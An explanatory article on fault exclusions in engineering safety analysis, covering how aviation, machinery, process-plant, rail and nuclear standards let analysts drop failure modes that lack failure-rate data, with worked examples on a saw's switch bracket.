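# Setting aside failure modes as improbable when there are no failure-rate data

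## Failure modes, failure rates and what it means to drop one

A safety analysis starts from a list of the ways a system can fail, called failure modes, such as a valve sticking open, a cable breaking or a program returning yesterday's reading. Analysts can use records to work out how often some failure modes happen. Others have no records, because the part is new or nobody has yet seen one fail. One common response is to drop these from the analysis on the ground that they will not happen. Machinery engineers call the recorded decision to do this a fault exclusion, or just an exclusion. It rests on engineering judgement, a conclusion that qualified people draw from knowledge and experience rather than calculate from data. The practice developed around metal parts, wiring and relays, and people who assess AI systems now face the same choice with much shorter failure histories.

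### Listing the ways to fail

The usual tool is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists the ways each part of a system can fail and works out how each failure would affect the whole. The *Fault Tree Handbook* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives an example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. From experience with the type, the analyst attributes 90% of failures to open circuits, 5% to short circuits and 5% to 28 other modes, such as a weak signal or an intermittent ground. An open circuit in one amplifier does no harm because the other keeps working, but a short circuit in either disables the pair. The 28 other modes might or might not do so, and the handbook's rule is to count doubtful cases as fatal. Each amplifier therefore has two categories of failure counted as fatal,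 each with a probability of 5% of 1 in 1,000, and the four probabilities add up to 2 in 10,000.

Other assumptions give very different figures for the same pair. Counting every failure of either amplifier as fatal gives 2 in 1,000. Assuming that the pair fails only when both amplifiers fail, each independently of the other, gives 1 in a million. Both calculations start from the same failure probabilities and differ only in which failure modes they count as bringing the system down. The 28 miscellaneous modes account for half of the 2 in 10,000, so an analyst who left them out for lack of data would have reported 1 in 10,000, and the table would have looked just as thorough.

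A fault tree works in the opposite direction, starting with the accident, such as "the saw blade turns while the guard door is open". The analyst asks what could directly cause it, then what could lead to each of those causes, and so on down to failures of single parts. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. Vesely and colleagues compare the method to Sherlock Holmes working back from the evidence to the crime.

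Neither method yields a complete list. The *Fault Tree Handbook* says that nobody can identify every failure mode, singly and in combination, for a system of some complexity: "Exhaustiveness in the analysis is a luxury that we cannot afford." NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) similarly cautions that a tree covers only the faults that the analyst assesses to be realistic. Causes that the analyst thought unrealistic and causes that the analyst never thought of are therefore both missing from the tree, and someone who sees only the finished tree cannot tell them apart.

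### What a failure rate describes

A failure rate is how often a failure occurs per hour of operation or per use. If an office has 500 light bulbs, each lit for 2,000 hours a year, and the caretaker replaces 50 burnt-out bulbs in a year, the rate is 50 failures per million bulb-hours. The rate is useful because these are random hardware failures, meaning that physical degradation causes each failure at an unpredictable time but the rate across all the bulbs is stable. The caretaker can therefore sensibly order 50 bulbs for next year without knowing which ones will fail.

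A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design, software or training, and it recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur. For example, a calendar program that cannot handle 29 February runs without error for years, then every copy fails on the same day, although nothing has worn out. Unless someone fixes the fault, they all fail again four years later. A test that lasts from March to January will not reveal the fault, however many copies are tested.

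How often such a fault shows itself depends on the operational profile, meaning the inputs and conditions that a system meets in use and how often it meets them. Two identical cars have different profiles if one does a long motorway run each week and the other makes ten cold starts a day in town. Someone who opens the calendar program daily meets the bad date about once in 1,461 days, while a bookkeeper who opens it only on the last day of each February meets it one time in four. Any failure rate quoted for the program therefore applies only to a particular pattern of use.

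Several parts can also fail through one shared cause, which is called common cause failure. For example, a power cut stops two alarm clocks plugged into the same socket. The figure of 1 in a million for the two amplifiers holds only if nothing of this kind can happen. If they shared a power supply that failed once in 10,000, the pair would be about a hundred times more likely to fail than that figure suggests.

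### Likelihood in words

When engineers have no usable failure rates, they describe probability in words instead. MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sorts mishaps (unintended events that kill, injure or do damage) into six levels of probability. The descriptions below are for the life of a single item, and the figures come from an appendix that offers them only as an example.

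| Level | Description, shortened | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | Likely to occur often | 1 in 10 or more |
| Probable (B) | Will occur several times | from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Occasional (C) | Likely to occur sometime | from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Remote (D) | Unlikely, but possible | from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 |
| Improbable (E) | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | below 1 in a million |
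| Eliminated (F) | Incapable of occurring | none |

The last two rows, "improbable" and "eliminated", mean different things. For a whole fleet, the standard describes "improbable" as "Unlikely to occur, but possible", and an improbable mishap that could kill someone still carries a Medium risk. "Eliminated" is for identified hazards that are no longer present. The Department of Defense added that level in the 2012 revision, which does not allow training, warnings or protective equipment to move a mishap into it. The scale has no level for a hazard that is still present but that the analyst feels sure will never hurt anyone. Such a hazard belongs under "improbable" and stays in the risk assessment.

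Under the standard, numerical data are preferable if they are appropriate and representative. Without such data, reliance on the verbal descriptions is "necessary and appropriate". A lack of data therefore changes how the analyst expresses the likelihood, but does not justify dropping the entry. The Department of the Air Force (2026) explicitly forbids anyone at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex to exclude a hazard merely because they cannot quantify it.

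The wording quoted here dates from 11 May 2012. The edition in force, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. The Air Force prepares the text for the whole Department. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a set of Pentagon slides titled *MIL-STD-882E*, link the change to the Department's plan for reducing civilian harm. They also report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a council approved. The Arnold rules, dated 1 May 2026, still cite 882E with Change 1.

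### An exclusion enters a zero

Suppose a safety function has to stop a saw when someone opens the guard door. It can fail in three ways. The switch contact can weld shut (2 failures per ten million hours), the relay can stick (3), or the bracket that holds the switch can work loose (5). Any one of these defeats the function, so the rates add:

2 + 3 + 5 = 10 per ten million hours, or one failure per million hours.

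Now the analyst excludes the third. The bracket is bolted and locked, and nobody in the firm remembers one coming loose. The sum becomes:

2 + 3 + 0 = 5 per ten million hours, or one failure per two million hours.

The function now looks twice as reliable on paper, although the saw hasn't changed. Leaving a failure mode out of the sum gives the same total as entering its rate as zero, so excluding it means claiming that its rate is zero.

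Read literally, the exclusion sets the bracket's failure rate to zero, which is more than any analyst needs to claim. If the true rate were 0.05, the total would be 5.05, and the difference would not matter. Suppose the buyer will accept any total up to 7 per ten million hours. The exclusion then does no harm as long as the bracket fails less than 2 times in ten million hours. People can debate that claim using drawings and vibration tests, but recording only a zero hides it. Real cases are also harder than this example, which gives the bracket's rate as 5. Without failure-rate data for the bracket, the analyst has only the other two rates, 2 and 3, and the exclusion fills the gap with the most favourable number available.

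Counting the bracket's failure rate as zero can also change who must approve the risk. Suppose the saw runs for 15,000 hours in its life and, pessimistically, that every loss of the function permanently maims somebody's hand, which the Department of Defense classes as a "critical" outcome. With all three modes included, the chance of this over the saw's life is about 1.5 in 100, which is "probable" on the appendix's example bands and makes the risk High. Without the bracket, the chance is about 0.75 in 100, which is "occasional" and makes the risk Serious. At Arnold, the Department of the Air Force requires the commander of the complex to approve a High risk and have it reviewed every year. A Serious risk needs approval from a group or division head and a review every two years.

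The same arithmetic shows why the Department of the Air Force calls a hazard probability meaningless without a stated period of exposure. Over 15,000 hours, a rate of one failure per million hours gives a probability of about 1.5%, which is near the top of the scale, although the rate alone seems to belong at the bottom.

An exclusion that was harmless at first can also become harmful when the rest of the design improves. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives a general example in which an analysis covers events with probabilities of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores those of about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate the parts that the analysis covers, which lowers the calculated failure probability to 1 in a million. The ignored events, still at about 1 in 10,000, now dominate, so the system is a hundred times less safe than its designers believe. Vesely and colleagues blame such neglect for the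 absurdly small failure probabilities, down to 1 in 10^18, that naive calculations produce. They take such a figure to mean that the system will fail in some way that nobody considered.

The same can happen with the saw. If its makers add a second switch and a second relay, the rates of the first two failure modes fall almost to zero. But if both switches are mounted on the same bracket, the true failure rate is still about 5 per ten million hours, nearly all of it from the failure mode that the analyst removed.

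### Four things that can happen to an entry

Excluding the bracket failure is different from ranking it as unlikely, though the two are easily confused. An analyst who ranks it as unlikely writes "remote" or "improbable" beside the resulting mishap and keeps it on the list, where it still counts towards the risk. One loose bracket in a large fleet is consistent with the failure being rare, but it refutes an exclusion, which amounts to saying that the failure does not happen. This is one reason why safety standards that allow exclusions attach conditions to them.

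Accepting the risk is a separate step, usually taken by a different person. The Department of Defense requires the appropriate authority to accept the risk of every known hazard before the system exposes anyone to it, and to do so again if later mishap reports or user feedback show the risk to be higher or lower than people thought. The official who signs may fully expect a few brackets to come loose and still judge the saw worth having. Once an analyst has excluded the bracket, no one is asked to accept its risk. The analyst has then settled, perhaps without anyone noticing, a question that would otherwise have gone to the person answerable for it.

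The remaining possibility is that nobody thought of the bracket. The total is still 5 per ten million hours, and the fault tree looks the same as it does after an exclusion. The two cases differ only in the written record. An exclusion leaves an entry with a reason, which a later reader who knows something about vibration can challenge, whereas an oversight leaves no entry.

Oversights are common where one part or team meets another, because each team checks its own work. One of the engineers behind the *Fault Tree Handbook* worked in his youth as a draftsman on minesweepers, in an office with separate sections for hull, wiring and plumbing. When the office tried to draw up a composite plan of the gyro room, it found that the door would not open properly because a drain from the toilet on the deck above was in the way. The sections had overlooked the possibility of a blocked door rather than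 judged it improbable.

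## When safety standards let an analyst exclude a failure mode

Regulators and standards committees for aircraft, machinery, process plant and railway signalling differ on which written reasons are good enough to exclude a failure mode. A machine builder who has locked the bolts on a saw's switch bracket can usually exclude the bracket coming loose, but an aircraft designer whose passengers depended on the same bracket would have to assume that it comes loose and show that the aircraft survives.

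### Aircraft: assume the failure, whatever its probability

Section 25.1309 is the US rule on systems in large passenger aeroplanes. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, describes one accepted way of complying with it, though manufacturers may propose others. The rule requires that any "catastrophic" failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause it. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

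"Extremely improbable" means that the FAA does not expect the condition to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. The corresponding probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so a condition with a rate of exactly one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring at least once.

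The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the British certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or one per ten million hours. Adding up every hazard to check the total was impractical, so the authority assumed at most 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, one per billion hours. The figure is therefore an allowance based on rough assumptions, and the authority did not apply it to single failures.

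The FAA does not let designers exclude a single failure as improbable, even at a calculated rate of one in a trillion. They must assume that any single element, component or connection can fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and must make sure that the result is not catastrophic.

The circular allows a narrow exception. A single failure need not count if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that the failure mode "simply would not occur". Another passage describes a theoretical failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. The applicant must identify the case, and if the FAA accepts it, the applicant can exclude the failure mode from the analysis. The FAA forbids using probabilistic methods to make this assessment.

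The exemption also covers a failure mode that could occur only as part of an unrelated catastrophe. Suppose a cable runs along the middle of the fuselage and could be cut only if the fuselage broke in two. The aircraft would already be lost, so the cut cable would add nothing to the risk.

The ban on using probability to judge a failure mode improbable fits the FAA's view that data on component failure rates are not typically precise enough for accurate estimates. The FAA also does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion on its own if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Because applicants cannot simply present a small enough number, they have to explain what would physically have to happen for the part to fail, and other engineers can check the explanation.

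The saw bracket would not pass the test, which requires a conclusion that any experienced person would reach, because bolts work loose under vibration and most mechanics have retightened a few. Strength calculations would not change this, since ruling out one cause of a failure mode does not rule out the failure mode. For example, aircraft structure has to meet a damage-tolerance requirement, which roughly means that it must carry its loads despite fatigue cracks and other damage until an inspection finds them. For most structural elements inside systems, the FAA does not accept meeting this requirement as sufficient reason to assume that the element will not fail, because such elements also fail from causes that the requirement does not address. The main structural elements of the landing gear are among the few exceptions.

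An analyst can also miss an important failure mode by looking only at the common ones. The FAA notes that a part-by-part FMEA typically covers only the dominant modes, such as the loss of a command signal, and not obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats the monitor meant to catch the fault. To show that no single failure is catastrophic, the applicant may have to use a fault tree to search for such obscure modes.

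Applicants can rely more on engineering judgement when an accident requires several failures together. For a very simple and conventional installation, an applicant may be able to rate a catastrophic condition as extremely improbable without any calculation, based on the installation's redundancy, the independence and isolation of the duplicated channels, and the reliability record of the technology. To do the same for a complex system, the applicant must rigorously establish that it is similar to an earlier design in all relevant respects, including installation, and show that the earlier design complies. This typically requires access to all of the earlier design's data. Both approaches rate the condition's probability rather than exclude it from the analysis.

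The FAA still regulates failures whose probability it accepts that nobody can calculate. Evacuations vary too much to define a scenario for calculating the reliability of escape equipment, so the FAA exempts this equipment from the probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It treats certain single brake failures similarly, and a separate rule limits their effect to at most doubling the stopping distance.

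The FAA is more lenient about crew errors, which it does not consider feasible to quantify. If the crew can recognise the warning and the necessary action does not overload them, the analyst may assume they perform it successfully. This sets the probability of a mistake to zero without any data, much as an exclusion does for a bracket, although the circular does not call it an exclusion. The safeguard is a review by pilots, engineers and human factors specialists, which may need confirmation in a simulator or in flight when the situation is complex.

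Whatever the method, the applicant has to identify and justify the assumptions, data sources and techniques behind the analysis. Where a critical assumption cannot be validated, the FAA wants the applicant to make the analysis or design more conservative, or to show that the conclusion does not depend on that assumption. Service data may later justify less conservatism, such as longer intervals between checks.

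### Machinery: published lists of faults

Machine builders have more freedom. Their main standard, ISO 13849, grades safety functions by performance level, from a, the least demanding, to e. Under clause 6.1.10 of Part 1, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a designer may base an exclusion on the technical improbability of the fault, on generally accepted technical experience, or on technical requirements arising from the application and its particular hazard. The technical documentation must justify the exclusion in detail. The FAA's exemption allows no compromise between safety requirements and the theoretical possibility of a fault, but ISO 13849 treats exclusion as such a compromise, according to DOLD's *Fault exclusion*, a glossary entry from a maker of safety relays.

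Part 2 of the standard lists the faults. A draft of its third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts. Each entry gives either the conditions under which a designer may exclude the fault or the word "None". The table below gives a selection.

| Part | Designers may exclude, on conditions | Designers may not exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Screw, shaft, pin or similar | Loosening, fracture, wear, deformation, sticking | (no entry) |
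| Cable | Short circuit between fixed and protected conductors | A break |
| Resistor | Short circuit, for certain types of construction | A break; drift to between half and twice the nominal value |
| Position switch | Contact fails to open, if the switch has direct opening action | Contact fails to close |
| Relay | Normally open and normally closed contacts both closed, if the contacts are mechanically linked | Contact fails to open; contact fails to close |
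| Capacitor | (no entry) | Short circuit, break, change of value |
| Integrated circuit | (no entry) | Every listed fault, including software faults |

Direct opening action means that a rigid part forces the contacts apart without relying on a spring.

For the saw's safety function, the draft lets the designer exclude loosening, and so the bracket's failure, if the material, manufacturing process, treatment and locking means were chosen carefully and for a specified lifetime. It also lets the designer exclude the failure of a switch contact to open if the switch has direct opening action. The relay's failures can't be excluded, so a designer who used both exclusions would report only its 3 failures per ten million hours instead of 10.

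That difference can raise the saw from performance level c, which allows up to 30 dangerous failures per ten million hours, to d, which requires fewer than 10. Excluding the bracket alone would lower the failure rate enough for d, but the standard also sets requirements for how the parts are arranged.

ISO bases the lists on experience and consensus in the international community that writes safety standards, and cites no failure statistics for them. Many of the conditions are not numerical. ISO explains in the draft that words such as "robust" and "sufficient" emphasise a requirement and do not represent specific figures. Some related design principles do include numbers. For example, over-dimensioning a switched contact means keeping the current below half its rated value and the expected number of operations to no more than 10% of its electrical durability. Designers can adapt the lists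 to a particular machine if they justify and document each departure.

An exclusion is valid only under certain conditions, such as the parts operating within their specified ratings. A change in manufacturing can break such a condition even if the design stays the same. When makers use lead-free processes, tiny needles called tin whiskers can grow from the plating, sometimes to several hundred micrometres, and connect two contacts. If the risk of whiskers is high, ISO calls the exclusion of a short-circuited resistor "useless". ISO's draft still allows short circuits between neighbouring tracks to be excluded on some low-voltage circuit boards with gaps as small as 100 micrometres, because the tracks are usually bare copper and nobody has so far reported whiskers on circuit boards.

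### A position switch with a failure rate of zero

The German institute for occupational safety and health, IFA, publishes SISTEMA, a program that calculates performance levels. *The SISTEMA Cookbook 4* (Hauke, Apfeld and colleagues, 2020) shows how to enter an exclusion in it, using the example of a position switch that monitors a guard on a printing or paper-processing machine. The user types in a dangerous failure rate of 0, and the program ticks a box marked "fault exclusion".

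The zero is allowed only if operators do not need regular access to the danger point behind the guard, the required performance level is at most d, and the switch and its installation meet their respective electrical standards. The example would not cover the same switch on a guard that somebody opens every few minutes. The permission comes from a standard for printing and paper machines. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that standards of this type apply the general requirements to one kind of machine. Hauke and colleagues consider a zero for a whole subsystem justified only in exceptional cases.

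A user who enters the zero also no longer has to state how many of the switch's faults the control system can detect, or analyse common cause failures. If the switch is the only subsystem, the program displays a yellow warning that the entire safety function depends on exclusions, and the user decides whether that is right.

Permission to exclude a failure mode can be withdrawn. The first edition of the cookbook, in 2012, used the emergency stop button as its example. The next edition of ISO 13849-1 treated emergency stops differently, so Hauke and colleagues no longer recommend excluding the whole device. A designer who copied the old calculation into a new machine would be counting the device's failures as zero against their current advice.

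A more revealing case in the same cookbook is the rotary encoder, which measures how fast a shaft turns by scanning a pattern on a disc. It sends out two signals, the sine and the cosine of the shaft's angle. Their squares should always add up to 1, so the control system can use that sum as a check. Hauke and colleagues argue that no single component fault could corrupt both signals without failing the check. The signals also cannot freeze, because the encoder contains no component that could store them. This argument uses no failure rate. It depends on which components the circuit contains, so anyone with the circuit diagram can dispute it.

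Checking that the squares of the two signals add up to 1 does not detect a break in the mechanical link between the motor and the encoder. If the link breaks, the disc stops turning and both signals hold still, but their squares still add up to 1. The control system then registers the machine as stationary while the motor runs. A designer can count this failure in the total, fit a second encoder with its own link and compare the two, or rely on an exclusion by the encoder's manufacturer, who has made the link much stronger than it needs to be. The exclusion removes a failure that the check cannot detect from the calculation, so the case for the link's strength has to be good. Hauke and colleagues ask for particular attention to it in category 4 systems, which have the strictest architecture.

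### Limits at the top, and defaults for missing data

*Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), reports that the machinery standard now bars designers from claiming the highest level, performance level e, for a subsystem solely on the judgement that faults can be excluded. Previously this restriction appeared only in a separate technical report. For position switches, ISO's draft rules out excluding either mechanical or electrical faults at level e, and requires redundancy. Designers can still exclude faults in the mechanical parts of emergency stop devices, up to a maximum number of operations.

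In category 4, a build-up of undetected faults must not defeat the safety function. Even here, designers can exclude some faults. The 2023 edition adds a note that, according to DGUV, lets them leave out of the build-up undetected failures that are conceivable in theory but irrelevant in practice, as long as they document and verify the reasoning. Without the note, a strict reader could take the requirement to cover every conceivable fault.

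Machine builders often lack failure-rate data, and the standard has a procedure for this that is separate from exclusion. According to DGUV, if other methods of estimation do not apply, a designer may assume that each channel of the control logic has a mean time to dangerous failure of ten years. For a single channel with well-tried components, the assumed time is 30 years. Ten years corresponds to about 114 dangerous failures per ten million hours, a far higher rate than any in the saw example, and the result can never exceed performance level c.

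The draft of Part 2 treats soft errors similarly. In a soft error, radiation flips a bit of memory without permanently damaging the chip. If the chip maker has published a rate, the designer adds the dangerous share to the total. In the draft's example, one megabyte of safety-related memory has 100 errors per billion hours, half of them dangerous, so it adds 50 dangerous errors per billion hours. If there is no usable information and no way to add protection in software, the designer can, as a last resort, reduce the chip's calculated mean time to dangerous failure by 10%.

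Under the machinery standard, missing data lead to a pessimistic default. To enter a zero for a failure mode, the designer needs a positive reason, such as a locked bolt or a contact that a rigid part forces open. An analyst who excludes a failure mode because nobody has a rate for it has confused the procedure for missing data with the procedure for exclusion.

### Process plant and general electronics: unlikely compared with the target

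IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical and electronic equipment, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both let the analyst exclude faults when determining hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a subsystem can suffer and still do its job. IEC 61508-2 allows this for a fault whose likelihood is very low in relation to the safety integrity the subsystem must achieve, and the analyst must justify and document the exclusion. IEC 61511-1 has essentially the same rule.

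This wording avoids the weakness of claiming a failure rate of zero, because the analyst claims only that the fault is negligible for a given target. Suppose the bracket came loose 0.5 times in ten million hours. The lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, allows up to 100 dangerous failures in that time for a function in frequent use, so the bracket would account for 0.5% of the allowance. SIL 3 allows only 1, so the bracket would account for half. An exclusion that is reasonable on one machine can therefore be wrong on another with an identical part.

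The rule's own weakness is that it gives no figure for "very low". An analyst without data has to judge whether an unknown rate is small compared with a known target. That is easier than estimating the rate itself, since an error of a factor of ten may not matter at SIL 1, although it could use up the whole allowance at SIL 3.

### Rail signalling: failure modes that are not credible

The European standard for electronic signalling systems, EN 50129, starts from a position close to the FAA's. At the two highest integrity levels, a system must stay safe after any single random hardware fault recognised as possible. An annex lists the failure modes of common components. An analyst who wants to treat a hazardous failure mode as non-credible usually relies on the component's inherent physical properties, and the annex explains how to justify the claim.

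A successful justification allows a simpler design. A single component can then perform a safety function without a duplicate to monitor it, provided that all of its credible failure modes are harmless. Signal engineers call this inherent fail-safety. The traditional example is the signalling relay. In one common design, the moving part falls under its own weight when the current stops, and one contact in each pair contains carbon, which does not weld to metal as two metal contacts can. Engineers can therefore exclude welded contacts on the basis of the contact materials.

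ISO's list for machinery does not let an analyst exclude the failure of an ordinary relay's contact to open. The two positions are compatible because an ordinary relay has metal contacts that can weld and often a spring that can break. An exclusion applies only to a particular construction, so an analyst cannot justify one from the word "relay" on a parts list.

### Mechanism and measured rates compared

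| Field | Grounds for exclusion | Role of probability | Record | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes (FAA) | Any experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur; implausible physics | Not allowed in this assessment | Applicant identifies the case, FAA accepts it | Designers must assume all other single failures |
| Machinery (ISO 13849) | Improbability, accepted experience, requirements of the application | Judged in words; an excluded subsystem can enter the calculation as 0 | Detailed justification in the technical documentation | No subsystem reaches level e on exclusions alone |
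| General electronics and process plant (IEC 61508, IEC 61511) | Very low likelihood compared with the required integrity | Compared with a numerical target | Justification and documentation | Covers the count of faults that a subsystem can tolerate |
| Rail signalling (EN 50129) | Inherent physical properties of the component | Secondary to the physical argument | Justification by the annex's procedure | At the top two levels, any other possible single fault must leave the system safe |

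None of these rules requires the analyst to base an exclusion on a measured failure rate, and the FAA's rule forbids it. The IEC standards come closest to requiring a number, but even under them the analyst compares a judgement with a target. Usually, the analyst has to know how the part could fail and identify something that prevents it. Nuclear engineers make a similar argument about reactor pressure vessels, based on the quality of the steel and its inspection.

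The electrical entries in ISO's draft fit this pattern well. Two fixed and protected wires can short-circuit only if something gets through the insulation and bridges the gap, and the designer can name what prevents that. A wire can break at any weak point along its length, and the draft never lets a designer exclude that failure. Integrated circuits get no exclusions, and one entry in their list covers hardware faults that go unnoticed because the circuit is so complex. The list treats software faults the same way. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition of Part 1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. A simple part does not automatically qualify for exclusion. Engineers understand well how the thin insulation inside a capacitor breaks down, and so they have reason to expect it to fail.

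Standards also rely partly on past experience, which is their weakest basis for excluding a failure mode. The FAA accepts a good service record on similar aircraft as support for a rating, and the ISO draft relies on experience when it accepts an ordinary solder mask as the protective layer on a circuit board. Such experience shows that a failure has not turned up under past conditions, but it gives less protection than a known mechanism when conditions change. When electronics makers gave up leaded solder, for example, they had to reconsider short circuits they had excluded for years.

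## Building and recording the case for an exclusion

To exclude the failure of the saw's switch bracket, the builder needs a better reason than that nobody in the firm remembers one coming loose. The standards demand a written justification but leave most of its construction to the analyst. A sound case takes seven steps:

1. State the failure mode exactly.
2. Name every mechanism that could produce it.
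3. Give the ground for ruling out each mechanism.
4. List the conditions of validity, meaning whatever must stay true for the exclusion to hold.
5. Have someone independent try to refute the case.
6. Record it.
7. Name what will reopen it.

An analyst who starts at step 3, with a reason the part is strong, will easily overlook any mechanism that the reason does not cover.

### The failure mode and its mechanisms (steps 1 and 2)

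"Bracket failure" is too vague to exclude. The bracket could snap, bend or slide a few millimetres, and a good argument against one of these may be useless against the others. A better description of the failure is "the bracket moves more than 1.5 mm, so that opening the guard door no longer opens the switch contact". It is based on the bracket's function, so it covers every movement with the same dangerous effect. No single event would contradict a claim like "the bracket is reliable", but with the more specific description, anyone who finds a displaced bracket can tell whether the exclusion was wrong.

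A mechanism is the process that brings the failure about, such as vibration, fatigue or a careless repair. Checklists help analysts find mechanisms they would otherwise miss. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) reproduces one from a railway standard. It covers normal operation, emergency operation, foreseeable misuse, interfaces, maintenance, human factors and the natural environment. Applied to the bracket, it points to mechanisms such as a fitter leaving out a washer or a plank knocking the bracket sideways. The list omits deliberate misuse, so analysts have to consider separately whether a worker might bend the bracket to keep the saw running with the door open.

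Design errors also belong on the list. Schäbe points out that a part made too thin can fail by fatigue, although a part of the right size would not. Support for this step is strong if an outsider who knows how similar parts fail has nothing to add, and weak if the list contains only mechanisms the designer already has an answer for.

### Four kinds of ground, ranked (step 3)

Each failure mechanism needs its own ground for exclusion. The usual grounds, from strongest to weakest, are that the designer has removed the mechanism, that physics leaves a wide margin, that the design closely resembles proven ones, and that experts do not believe the failure will happen. A ground is stronger when fewer things have to stay true for it to hold and when another engineer can check them more easily.

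If the builder machines the bracket and the frame from one piece of metal, there is no bolt to work loose. An inspector can confirm this by looking, and it stays true even if the saw vibrates more than expected. However, removing one failure mechanism can introduce another. Welds in a reactor vessel can crack, so Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants designers to use as few as is practicable. But fewer welds mean larger forgings, and steelmakers find it harder to give a large forging good properties throughout. ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Integrity of metal structures, systems and components* (2024), therefore asks for a balance between the number of welds and the size of the forgings.

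With a margin, the mechanism could still operate, but the loads are far below what it needs. Suppose vibration puts a stress of 14 megapascals on the bracket, and its steel can withstand 70 indefinitely. This factor-of-five margin is strong support if somebody measured the load and tested the steel, but weak if both figures are guesses. A margin ranks lower than removal because it depends on both figures staying true. A larger motor, for example, could raise the stress enough to eliminate the margin. Schäbe also warns that a single strong influence can make earlier data irrelevant. For example, contact with a railway's high-voltage traction supply immediately destroys equipment that cannot withstand it, however well the equipment did in the laboratory.

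An argument from similarity depends on the differences between two designs being harmless, and people can be wrong about which differences matter. The makers of the vessel head and bottom dome for the French reactor Flamanville 3 used an established type of steel, but the ingots were larger than those for earlier reactors and were cast differently. ONR reports that tests on a forging made by the same route found about 0.30% carbon in one region, above the 0.22% that the specification allowed. Samples from that region absorbed an average of 52 joules in an impact test, below the 80 joules that the design code required.

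Similarity to parts already in service works better as a second argument beside a calculated margin than as the only argument. It offers some protection against a forgotten mechanism, because years of service expose a part to every mechanism at work, whereas a calculation covers only the mechanism it was written for. For that reason, similarity could arguably rank above a margin, and a million identical brackets on identical saws would outweigh a calculation based on guessed loads. But few builders have that much experience to draw on, and ONR considers operating experience alone unlikely to be an adequate basis for a safety case.

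Expert opinion alone is the weakest ground because other engineers cannot check it, and experts can differ widely about the same rare failure. Analysts still need experts to identify failure mechanisms and to judge whether a test is relevant. If an expert can explain why the bracket will stay in place, that explanation is usually one of the stronger grounds, and the analyst should record it instead of the expert's conclusion.

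An exclusion is only as strong as the weakest reason for ruling out any of its mechanisms. If the builder has removed four mechanisms and relies on a colleague's opinion to rule out the fifth, the whole exclusion depends on that opinion.

### Conditions, challenge, record and reopening (steps 4 to 7)

Each ground for an exclusion is valid only under certain conditions. The fatigue margin, for example, holds only for a particular vibration level, steel and number of years. A strong condition specifies a measurable limit and the person who checks it. "Normal use" and "proper maintenance" are weak conditions because people can disagree about whether they have been met. A device that enforces the limit is better still. ONR expects a pressure vessel to have written operating limits, backed where necessary by equipment such as overpressure protection.

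The independent reviewer should not have designed the part or be answerable for the project's schedule. A useful instruction to the reviewer is "The bracket came loose last night. Explain how." Explaining an imagined failure is harder than finding the argument reasonable. A signature from a colleague who has checked the arithmetic is weak support. ONR's guidance sets a higher standard for people who search reactor steel for cracks. They usually have to pass blind trials, in which they examine test pieces without knowing where the flaws are, and the body that assesses them must be free from external pressure. A firm could test its reviewers similarly by planting an error in a copy of an old case.

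A good record lets someone who wasn't involved trace each reason for the exclusion to a drawing, measurement or test, and read the reviewer's objections and the replies. An entry such as "Fault excluded, good engineering practice" gives a later reader nothing to check. Even a full record can rest on unreliable documents. ONR warns that construction records may not show weld repairs accurately, and wants operators to check whether suppliers' certificates are genuine, perhaps on a sample basis. It therefore helps to record who examined the actual part.

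Finally, the record should list the events that will reopen the case and name the person who will watch for them. "Review as necessary" is weak because it makes nobody responsible for noticing these events. Some of them will happen at other plants. In 2012, an inspection at the Belgian nuclear plant Doel 3 found thousands of flaws in the steel of the reactor vessel, and a later inspection found similar flaws at Tihange 2. The flaws were cracks caused by hydrogen in the steel. The association of western European nuclear regulators recommended that its members review the manufacturing records of reactor vessels in their own countries. The operator of Sizewell B in England wrote a new justification for running its reactor and proposed extra inspections.

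### Incredibility of failure

The British case for reactor pressure vessels is the most demanding use of this kind of argument. The vessel is a thick steel container that holds the nuclear fuel and its cooling water. Engineers normally guard against a part's failure by adding another layer of protection, but they cannot provide a second vessel to take over if the first splits open. Instead, they try to show that the vessel's failure is "incredible", meaning so unlikely that the safety case can discount it.

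*The demonstration of incredibility of failure in structural integrity safety cases* (Bullough, Burdekin and colleagues, 2001) sets out an advisory group's view of how engineers should show that failure of a nuclear structure is incredible. The paper defines incredible as less than one failure in ten million years of operation. The demonstrated rate for conventional pressure vessels is one failure in 100,000 years, so the nuclear claim is a hundred times stronger than their record supports.

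Nuclear operating experience does little to distinguish the conventional failure rate from the incredible one. According to ONR, the world's water-cooled reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years by the end of 2015. With one vessel per reactor, we would expect 0.15 failures in that time at the conventional rate and 0.0015 at the incredible rate, so a record with no failures is likely in either case.

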